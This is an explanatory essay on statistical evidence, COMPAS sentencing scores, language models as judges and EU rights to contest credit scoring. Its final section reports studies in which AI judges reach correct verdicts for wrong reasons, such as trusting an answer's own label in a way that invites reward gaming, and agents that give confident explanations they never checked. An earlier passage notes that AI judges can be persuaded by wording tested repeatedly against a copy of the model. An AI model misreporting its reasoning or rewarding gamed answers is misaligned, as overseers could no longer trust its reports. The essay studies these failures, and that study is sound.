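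Most people think a court should not convict him. Yet they would probably convict a man on the word of a guard who had clearly seen him join in, even if such identifications were right only 95% of the time. Convicting a hundred men on such evidence would punish about five innocent people, while convicting everyone in the yard would punish one. So fear of error can't explain why people prefer the guard's evidence.

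### Three explanations

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that courts need evidence with the right causal connection to the defendant's guilt. If the guard saw the man attack, the attack caused the testimony. The 99% figure has no such connection to this man. Thomson's argument captures much of what bothers people, but a court can never observe the connection directly, and it doesn't exist if the guard mistook the man for someone else. So there is only a 95% chance that the connection exists, and Thomson has to explain why that is better than a 99% chance of guilt.

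David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) asked instead whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant were innocent. Philosophers call evidence that passes this test "sensitive". The guard's testimony probably passes, as the eyewitness's does in the Blue Bus puzzle, because the guard would have said something else if the man had hidden. The film would look much the same either way. This explanation also has trouble with some cases. Suppose the guard saw the man attack, but hated him and would have accused him anyway. The testimony fails the test even though the guard is truthfully reporting what he saw.

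Enoch and his co-authors doubted that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, and suggested a practical reason for it. A prisoner who is deciding whether to join the attack has a reason to stay out only if doing so makes punishment less likely. The size of that reason is

$$P(\text{punished}\mid\text{joins in})-P(\text{punished}\mid\text{stays out})$$

If guards can identify 60% of attackers and wrongly name 2% of bystanders, a prisoner who stays out of an attack lowers his risk of conviction by 58 percentage points. If the court convicts everyone who was in the yard, staying out makes no difference to his risk. Similarly, if Blue Bus has to pay for every crash involving an unidentified bus because it runs most of the buses, its rival never pays for these crashes and has less reason to train its drivers.

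In a 2018 paper, Martin Smith considered what would need explaining if the verdict were wrong. If the guard names an innocent man, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a grudge. If prosecutors pick the one innocent prisoner at random, nothing has gone wrong, because one of the hundred was innocent and they happened to pick him. Smith holds that, however probable guilt is, evidence justifies a conviction only if the defendant's innocence would need explaining, as it would in the guard's case.

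These explanations differ on DNA evidence. Suppose the police find a suspect only by searching a database for the profile left at a crime scene. If he had been innocent, the search would almost certainly not have picked him out, so the evidence passes Enoch's test. But an innocent man who shares the profile is just unlucky, much like the prisoner who hid. Smith's account therefore seems to count against convicting on a database match alone, even when the chance of a coincidence is tiny. That is hard to accept, which makes the incentive explanation look more convincing.

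Loomis's case differs from all of these because he had admitted his crimes and the score concerned his future. Even if he were never going to offend again, his answers to the 21 questions would have been the same, so the scores fail Enoch's test. But the judge's own opinion that Loomis was "extremely high risk" also fails it, because the judge based it on the same history. Anyone who rejects COMPAS on this ground has to reject nearly all predictions in sentencing, including those made by people.

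The argument from incentives is more useful here because it distinguishes between the facts that go into a score. Loomis could have avoided some of his returns to custody, so a score that counts them gives people on parole a reason to follow the rules. Counting the fact that he was male creates no such incentive, because he could not have avoided it. Northpointe's guide says that the scores depend mostly on criminal history, but without the formula nobody in court could check how much of Loomis's score came from things he had done.

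### What refusing the figures costs

People who would convict the prisoner can reply that refusing good evidence produces more mistakes. Acquitting everyone in the yard leaves 99 guilty men unpunished, while convicting everyone punishes one innocent man. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Even if a wrongful conviction does ten times as much harm as a wrongful acquittal, convicting everyone does 10 units of harm and acquitting everyone does 99. Someone who preferred acquittal on these grounds would have to think a wrongful conviction more than 99 times as bad, and a court with that standard could hardly convict anyone on a witness's word.

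But this count considers only an attack that has already happened. If prisoners learn that courts will punish everyone in the yard whether or not they took part, the man who hid has no reason to hide next time. This objection is about results, so people who care only about results can accept it.

The innocent prisoner also has a complaint that does not depend on results. He can truthfully say that he hid, but all the others can say the same, and he has nothing else to dispute. A prisoner the guard wrongly names can ask how dark it was, where the guard was standing and whether the two of them had quarrelled. He may still lose, but he has a way to show the court that it is wrong about him. Loomis was between the two, because he could challenge the facts in his file but not the way COMPAS turned them into a score.

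How much worse sentencing would be without statistics depends on what judges would use instead. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that judges had often decided such matters by intuition, and results from Lin and colleagues suggest that intuition predicts worse than a formula in many settings. A judge who must predict has good reason to use a formula, but it can be one that everyone in the courtroom is able to read.

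### Being right and being entitled to decide

If one of Loomis's neighbours had correctly worked out that he deserved six years and locked him in a cellar for that long, the neighbour would still be a kidnapper. Legitimacy, the standing to impose a decision on people who may think it mistaken, is different from getting the decision right.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund called the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. An expert may know best what other people should do, but that does not put the expert in charge of them. Accuracy still matters in Estlund's view. He thinks a jury's verdict has authority even when it is mistaken, because a trial tends to do better than chance and people with widely differing reasonable views can accept it as a way to decide. A lottery lacks this authority because it does no better than chance,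 and rule by a few experts lacks it because people can reasonably reject the claim that these are the right experts.

COMPAS would pass the test of doing better than chance, though not by much. It is harder to say whether all reasonable people could accept it. Someone might reasonably object to counting a defendant's sex towards a prison sentence, even if doing so improves the forecast. Much of Estlund's theory depends on whose objections are reasonable, and his critics think the real disagreement is about that. But a secret formula is a problem under any version of the theory, because people can't tell whether they object to a procedure until they know what it is.

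Seth Lazar developed this last point in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that power is legitimate only if it is used in the right way and by someone with the authority to use it, and that ordinary competent members of the community must be able to find out whether both are true. They can do so only if the people in power can explain their decisions. So the state owes an explanation to all its citizens, and it would still have owed them one if Loomis had waived his own.

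By this standard, the Wisconsin hearing went badly, because officials could not tell the state's highest court how their own program treated sex. Publishing a simple formula with its test results would largely satisfy Lazar's argument, which does not require everyone to follow every step of a calculation. A network with millions of internal values would be harder to defend, because citizens would learn very little about how it makes decisions from seeing them all.

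*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, describes interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. Their belief that the authorities deserved obedience depended more on how fair they thought the procedures were than on whether they had got the outcome they wanted. They paid attention to whether officials listened to them, seemed neutral and treated them politely. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

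These were people's own reports, and those who already trusted the courts may have judged the procedures more kindly. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students rated a decision as fairer if they could give their opinion before it was made. Giving it after the experimenter had decided also raised their ratings, but by less. So people can feel fairly treated even when their opinion had no effect on the decision, and a court could use this to make a bad procedure popular. Tyler's findings explain why a court that ignores defendants may lose their cooperation, but a procedure that people like may still be illegitimate.

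### The case for judging authority by its results

Instrumentalists hold that the best procedure is the one with the best results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, traces many defences of opaque AI to this idea and connects it with the criminal trial, John Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. As Buijsman describes it, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed that procedure. On this view, an opaque program that made fewer errors than a judge would have a better claim to decide.

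The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how authority could depend on results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, an engineer who wants her bridge to stand has reason to follow the official load tables over her own estimates, because the tables are more reliable. An instrumentalist can use this account to answer the case of the neighbour with the cellar. Loomis would not act better on his own reasons by obeying anyone who happened to be right, and a society where neighbours enforced their own sentences would make more mistakes than one with courts.

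Raz's account might justify a judge in deferring to a risk score, since she has reason to predict well and the score may predict better than she can. But she also has reason to do other things, such as give people no more punishment than they deserve, and COMPAS does not help her with those. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. He later added that people must be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions. A judge can't know that about a program whose makers conceal how it works and which nobody has tested on people like the defendant. So even a theory that ties authority to results gives weak support to a secret score.

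Buijsman, arguing on the instrumentalists' own terms, objects that accurate advice may not lead to better decisions. Hatherley and colleagues made a similar objection about medicine. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help because people usually kept their own answer when the program disagreed. In another, recruiters did worse with a more accurate program than with a less accurate one because they put in less effort. Neither experiment involved judges, but they give a reason to test how judges sentence with COMPAS, not just how well it predicts.

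He proposes letting opaque programs support decisions only where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the program. This is close to Wisconsin's rule that the judge must give independent reasons, and it has the same weakness. A judge who has seen a high score may find other reasons for a long sentence more convincing than he otherwise would. He could then explain the sentence without mentioning that the score changed his decision. A court could reduce this risk by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score and explain any later change.

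### Language models as judges

COMPAS gives a judge one number, but a language model can write the whole judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case was a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with an earlier ruling.

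The earlier ruling strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported another experiment, on which state's law should apply to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. However, the study counted any departure from the governing law as an error, and some of the law was flexible enough to leave judges a choice.

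Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same tendency on a larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared three models, all since superseded, with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide justly disregarded the law. Asking a model for reasons made little difference. The models also varied much less than people did, which helps equal treatment but means that a model's mistake will tend to recur in every similar case.

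This consistency may be more limited than it looks. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question about whether a legal text covered a situation could completely change a model's answer. A model can thus give the same answer every time to one version of a case and a different answer to another version that no lawyer would distinguish from it. The models' answers also agreed only loosely with people's. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that such models are not yet fit for use by judges. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that chatbots came close to people in some judgments about what is reasonable but showed worrying patterns in others.

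A study covered in The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) found AI judges "very persuadable". That would matter a great deal in court, because lawyers could test a case on a copy of the same model hundreds of times and keep the wording that wins, which they can't do with a human judge. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo in much the same way.

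### Whose reasoning deserves rejection?

Posner and Saran leave open whether the models in the experiments are better judges because they stick to the law. They point out that most people would not want students on the bench, even though students followed the law more closely than judges did. But this doesn't show that following precedent is a fault, because students' lack of experience with witnesses, evidence and the effects of their decisions is a good reason to keep them off the bench.

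In the war crimes appeal, the judges' reasoning looks worse than the model's. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a conviction is legally sound. The judges seem to have known this, because Spamann and Klöhn found that they discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons but never how likeable the defendant was. If a judge had written that he upheld the conviction because he disliked the man, a higher court would have overturned the ruling. The evidence against the judges is limited, since only about eight of them saw each version of the case, and the precedent was weak enough that a careful judge might have given it little weight.

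Sentencing is different because the law itself tells judges to consider the person. Wisconsin requires them to weigh the offender's character along with the gravity of the offence and the need to protect the public. Suppose a woman carried drugs because her violent husband threatened their children. A model that gave her the standard sentence because the rule mentions only the weight of the drugs would ignore facts that matter legally and morally. Katz and Zamir found that models did this in similar conflicts when told to follow the law. If models also do it in sentencing, people should reject their reasoning in such cases.

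Letting judges show mercy also gives them room to act on prejudice. A judge who spares a defendant because he seems a decent young man may be responding to his character or to his accent, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. One remedy is to require judges to give their reasons. If a judge says he reduced a sentence because the defendant acted under a threat, the next defendant who did so can ask for the same reduction, but no judge could openly cite an accent. This would not catch every hidden motive, and people are often unaware of their own, but it gives lawyers a stated reason to test against the judge's other decisions.

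Models' stated reasons have a similar problem. Posner said in his lecture that it is not clear that these reasons are "the motivations for their actual decisions". He added that models learn from published judgments, which give the official reasons and omit much of what moved the judges. The models may therefore be rigid partly because judges who showed mercy wrote as if they had only applied the rules.

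Posner thinks judges will increasingly use AI behind the scenes, sometimes without admitting it. For close cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But Loomis could have argued with his score better if he had known what went into it and had a judge who could drop it from the case if he showed it was wrong. A human signature would not have helped him do that.

AI may take over more openly in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has developed a system meant to make decisions faster and much cheaper. Two companies that agree in advance to accept its rulings are much like Lee Sedol, who agreed to the rules of Go before AlphaGo made a move. If they dislike how it reasons, they can choose another arbitrator for their next contract. This defence of AI rulings is weaker when a customer had to accept a contract the company wrote, and a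 state that sends someone to prison cannot use it.

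## Credit scoring and the right to contest an automated decision

Customers can rarely choose which company scores their credit. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had rated her not creditworthy.

CK asked how the company had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her, but Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In 2019 the court found this inadequate. The company still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that CK had been told enough. She then took the city to court.

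The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received gave her a very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The court suspected that the company's account was untrue. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, what a proper explanation has to contain.

### What the company had to explain

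In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be short and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the operator from explaining it. In a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if the facts about her had been different. If the operator had used a different profile from the one she was shown, she was entitled to see it and to learn why the two differed.

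An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose more, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account. The CJEU did not require all of this. CK gets an explanation she can understand, but she may have to rely on someone else to find out whether it is true.

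A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. Disclosure to a court would have helped Eric Loomis, since the Wisconsin justices struggled to find out how COMPAS worked. The ruling did not settle CK's own dispute, which is up to the national court, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

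### When a score counts as a decision

The operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK. An earlier case from Germany dealt with companies that use this distinction to avoid giving explanations.

A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which facts it used or how it weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

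The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, customers could not find out how their score was calculated, because the bank would owe them an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret the EU's rule on automated decisions.

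Under the ruling, a customer's rights against the agency depend on how the lender uses the score, and she usually can't see how it does. A bank could have an employee sign off on each refusal. If he nearly always agrees with the score, the score presumably still determines the outcome, but if he often overrules it, the agency may have far fewer obligations to her.

### What the law grants, and when

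The outcome of both cases depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to have a human step in, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR does not specify what they must prove for a challenge to succeed.

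Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system, even if a person made the final decision. It entitles people to know what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were (quoted in Brandes 2026, *Record Sufficiency*).

For now this right may be of little use to a refused borrower. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act, apparently including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify such scoring systems as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the uses affected. Systems on the market by then will come under the Act only if their design changes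 significantly, so a private lender could avoid the Act for years by keeping an old scoring program. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) described the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU sent its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) to member states' delegates for discussion that February. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the first compromise had dropped the change to Article 22.

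### Told that a higher income would have helped

Suppose a bank gives every applicant 60 points, adds 2 for each €1,000 of yearly income, and subtracts 30 for each missed payment on file. It lends to anyone with at least 100 points. Marta earns €30,000 and her file shows one missed payment, so her score is

$$60+2\times30-30=90$$

The bank refuses her and writes that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €5,000 higher. This is true, since the extra income would have added the 10 points she lacked. This kind of statement is called a counterfactual explanation. A program can find one by searching for the smallest change to an applicant's data that reverses the decision. The search takes little computation, and no one has to understand the model to run it.

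Marta can use the letter in two ways. If the bank has an old figure for her income, she can send her payslips and ask it to reconsider. If the figure is right, she knows what to aim for before she applies again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls this second use recourse, which aims to change a future decision. To contest a past decision, she needs information good enough to support a demand that the bank revoke it.

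The letter doesn't give her that. If the program were perfect and Marta were certain to default, the bank could have sent her the same letter, because any cut-off leaves some people just below it. She also can't learn from the letter whether the bank's scoring rule is sound, including whether €1,000 of income should be worth 2 points and whether 100 points is a sensible minimum.

The statement about her income could even distract Marta from a mistake. Suppose another woman with the same name missed the payment. Marta's score should have been 120, and she should have got the loan. The statement is still true, but if Marta acts on it, she may work overtime for a year to make up for the other woman's missed payment.

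The same paper concludes that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. It proposes letting people try a limited number of changes of their own. The limit would protect lenders, since someone with unlimited questions could work out the formula. Marta could ask what would have happened with a clean payment record, and learn from the answer that hers isn't clean. But she has no reason to ask about a payment she doesn't know is on her file. Asking for the file itself, as Article 15 allows, would be a more reliable way to find it.

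### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. Let $y$ be 1 if Marta would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with her characteristics $x$ repays, and $\tau$ the lowest probability the bank will accept. There are then three decisions to compare, where 1 means approval:

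$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\begin{cases}1&p(x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad \hat d=\begin{cases}1&\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bank would make decision $d^*$ if it could see the future, and $d$ if it knew the true facts and probabilities. It actually makes $\hat d$, using its model's estimate $\hat p$ and the facts on file, $\tilde x$. These definitions give four things Marta might show, strongest first.

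| What Marta shows | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The bank is wrong about her: she would repay | Important facts that the model left out |
| The bank is wrong about what her characteristics warrant | Errors in her file, or equally good models that would approve her |
| The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | An explanation that conflicts with common sense about who should get a loan |
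| The model's estimate is off for someone similar to her | An explanation in which a fact counts in the wrong direction |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations of a model reach only the two lowest levels, even when people combine them with common sense. An explanation might show that Marta would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model's estimates are wrong for some applicants like her. But its estimate for Marta may be right, or so low that correcting it would not change the decision.

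Suppose Marta learns that €10 more income would have got her the loan. She may feel that she and someone who earns €10 more should get the same answer. If so, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the other person. Even this assumes too much in Marta's favour, because any cut-off has to separate some people who are nearly identical.

The false missed payment is much better evidence, because correcting it changes her own result. Important facts that the model never considered, such as €40,000 in savings, are also much better evidence. They could make it very likely that she would repay, but she can't prove that she would, and if the bank refuses her, nobody will ever find out. A student whom a program accuses of cheating is in a better position, because the accusation is about something she did or didn't do in the past, and her notes and drafts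 may show that she did the work.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues also count disagreement between models as strong evidence. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose two models each predict wrongly for a share $e$ of past borrowers, and both are wrong about the same borrower in a share $b$ of cases. For yes-or-no predictions, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

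$$\text{share they disagree on}=2(e-b)$$

If two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 borrowers, and 60 of those errors are shared, the models disagree about 80 people. Each is right about 40 of them and wrong about the other 40. Two equally accurate models always split their disagreements evenly. If an equally accurate rival model would have approved Marta, the bank can't defend its refusal by saying that its own model is right 90% of the time, because the rival is too.

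The bank could reply that disagreement between models makes Marta a doubtful borrower, and that it doesn't lend when in doubt. This policy is reasonable, but the bank would have to apply it to everyone. It would have to turn down people its own model approves whenever an equally good model would reject them, and so lose many customers. If it won't do that, Marta can fairly ask why doubt should count only against her. The accused student has a stronger argument, since most people think doubt about guilt should favour the accused.

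Marta would find this evidence hard to get in practice, because she can't train a rival model on the bank's records. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that existing EU law already gives people some rights to evidence of the kinds they describe. That is clearly right for errors in her file, but less clear for rival models, because the CJEU required an account of the procedure actually applied, and the bank never applied the rival models. A regulator with access to the bank's data could run the comparison more easily than any applicant.

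### Do people need a justification instead?

Even a perfect description of a scoring formula may not justify a decision based on it. Suppose the formula subtracts points from people who have moved house three times in two years, because frequent moves tend to go with money trouble. Marta, an applicant who has moved that often, can learn exactly how many points she lost without learning whether she is likely to miss a payment. To justify the decision, the lender would have to address that question, perhaps by showing that her rent and existing debts take up nearly all her income. She could then dispute the figures or argue that she can still afford the loan.

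Brandes reports that the researchers Henin and Le Métayer think the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions depends mainly on whether people can be given reasons for them and can contest them, and that explainability alone is not enough. One attraction of this view is that a good reason remains good however the program arrived at its decision. For example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis justifies the theorem regardless of how Claude found it.

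But a proof guarantees its conclusion, whereas reasons for refusing a loan only make default more or less likely. Most applicants have some facts in their favour and some against them, so someone who already knows that the program refused the loan can write a sensible letter citing the unfavourable facts, without mentioning that the refusal was based mainly on the applicant's address. If the address stood in for ethnic origin, the letter would hide the reason the applicant most needed to know. CK's case is a warning, because the company gave her information that suggested a good credit rating and did not indicate why she had been refused.

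Courts have long distrusted reasons that officials supply after a decision. Brandes describes how the US Supreme Court restated in 2020 that judges review the grounds a government agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones, partly so that people who challenge a decision don't have to answer reasons that keep changing. Brandes would apply a similar rule to decision records, because readers can't tell an honest account written later from a rationalisation.

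Recording reasons at the time of a decision is not enough by itself, because the record can be complete but false, or nearly empty. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained, as EU law requires, why they had restricted content. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule.

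A lender can test a stated reason, though, by removing the relevant fact and running the program again. If Marta's letter lists her debts as the reason but the program still refuses her with no debts, the letter probably leaves out something that mattered. The test isn't conclusive, since her debts and her moves might each have been enough for a refusal, but it would expose many invented reasons. So the lender should give Marta a justification she can argue with, and a regulator should be able to check that it matches what the program did. This check is harder when the program writes its own reasons, as language models do.

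### Is there anything to contest if the score was correct?

As Freiesleben and colleagues define it, contesting a decision starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. If Marta would have defaulted, the bank judged her correctly and has no mistake to fix. Nobody has a general right to a private loan, and the refusal may have spared her a debt she couldn't repay. Appeals also cost money, which other borrowers pay through higher charges. On this view, the bank owes her only advice about how to qualify next time.

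This argument is strongest against someone who would in fact have defaulted, but a "correct score" usually means something weaker. Suppose the bank earns €500 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €4,500 on one that she doesn't. With a probability of default $q$, lending is worthwhile only if

$$500(1-q)>4500q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q<10\%$$

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 20% risk of default. The bank would lose €50,000 in total by lending to all of them, so it is right to refuse any applicant it knows nothing more about. Yet 80 of them would have repaid, and refusing those 80 is a mistake in that sense, even though all 100 scores are correct as estimates.

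Marta can't get the loan just by insisting that she is one of the 80, because all the others can say the same. She needs to present facts that set her apart from them, such as her savings. The right to contest lets her do that even when the bank has calculated her score correctly. People whose refusals turn out to be correct also have to have this right, because nobody can tell in advance which refusals rest on a mistake like the other woman's missed payment.

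Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a different reason for allowing challenges. People who can't tell why a system acted will see even its accurate decisions as arbitrary, and may stop accepting its authority. He recommends short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a credible second look for anyone who objects. If a full explanation of each decision isn't feasible, he would accept published principles for the whole system. This argument is mainly about what the public will accept, so a bank whose customers never complain could ignore it. It has more force when every bank bases its lending decisions on the same agency's scores, because a customer who thinks her score is arbitrary can't avoid it by going to another bank.

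Marta may also object to the grounds for the decision. Suppose the bank used her religion to predict, correctly, that she would default. With narrow exceptions, Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on religion, health or ethnic origin, even when the prediction is accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside because they concern the lender's standards rather than its facts. Marta could still demand a new decision that ignores her religion, though the bank may then find lawful grounds to refuse her again.

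## Language models that reach the right answer for the wrong reasons

If Marta's bank replaced its scoring formula with a language model, the model could refuse her loan and also write the letter explaining why. She could check whether the reasons in the letter were good but couldn't easily tell whether they had produced the refusal.

A model can give good reasons that played no part in its decision, and it can also accurately report a bad reason that determined its decision. So when people find bad reasons attached to a correct answer, they still have to work out whether the model relied on those reasons or misreported how it decided.

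### Two judges with the same verdict

AI developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether such judges prefer the better of two answers for the same reasons as human experts. (This is a different group from the one that attacked KataGo.)

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers for which experts had recorded their preference and their reasons. A language model split each expert explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped the vague ones, which left three to seven per pair. Each AI judge then listed five reasons and gave a verdict. Another model compared the two lists and scored how well the judge's reason $j$ matched the experts' reason $i$, from 0 to 1. If the experts gave $n$ reasons and $s_{ij}$ is the score for a match, the overlap for one pair of answers is

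$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where $\pi$ is a way of matching the two lists that uses each reason at most once. This rule stops a judge from getting full marks for one broad remark, such as "B follows the instructions better".

In one example, a user wanted ads for Tips, with a message about playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the name Tips, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 scored 75% because it gave three of the experts' four reasons, on the name, the limit and B's omission. o3-mini's reasons were B's emoji, its clear labels and its description of its ads as "Under 100 Characters". None of these matched the experts' reasons, so o3-mini scored zero.

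That last reason is the most worrying, because o3-mini apparently relied on B's own label instead of counting. B's ads were short, so the verdict was right. But if developers used this judge to train another model, that model could get better verdicts by putting the same label on ads of any length.

Over the whole test, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its overlap with the experts was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on overlap. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", although nothing in their results suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything. The term usually refers to an AI system that hides its real goals during training.

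Low overlap doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, since a judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed. Two experts might not list the same reasons either. The training experiments are better evidence that the reasons matter. When the researchers rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, its overlap fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded reasons that matched the experts', the verdicts improved. The smaller of the two models trained this way averaged 82.9% on two standard tests, compared with 76.8% when rewarded for verdicts alone.

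### A physics result with the wrong explanation

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave AI agents a physics problem with a known solution. The agents were language models that can run programs and work through a long task. They could simulate a light detector buried in ice, and had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reached the detector.

A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. The short stretch of its path from which light heads straight for the detector produces a sharp burst, and scattered light arrives later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light is spread over about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second). One good way to separate them is therefore to measure how much of the light arrives within a short time $W$ of the first photon, or particle of light:

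$$f(W)=\frac{\text{photons arriving less than } W \text{ after the first}}{\text{all photons}}$$

For particles passing 10 metres from the detector, with $W$ set to one nanosecond, this share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Eulig gave five agents the question without mentioning this measure, and none of them found it. Three came close by calculating the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, this share separated the particles well, at 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a sharper burst at the start, but muons do.

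Their measure worked because electrons produced more light. At 10 metres, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. Among so many photons, a few are likely to arrive very late and stretch the time range. For example, if nearly all the photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds but one takes 100, the first quarter of the range lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains almost all of them. At 25 metres, both particles left only about four photons and both scored 0.51 on the measure. In a larger sample at that distance, muons scored slightly higher.

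The agents had noticed and reported that their measure got weaker with distance, but they were wrong about why it worked.

Eulig planted a false claim about electrons in the instructions for five agents, and all five rejected it after looking at their data. One of them then recommended measuring the spread of arrival times because, it said, the muon's path produced a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It had not checked this claim against its own table, which gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 metres, where its explanation predicted the largest difference.

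In all, Eulig found results that looked right but had wrong explanations in four of 20 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight by two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Newer models have since replaced all three. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website still gives the Gemini figure as four of eight, but the final version leaves out one case because the agent's result was also wrong.

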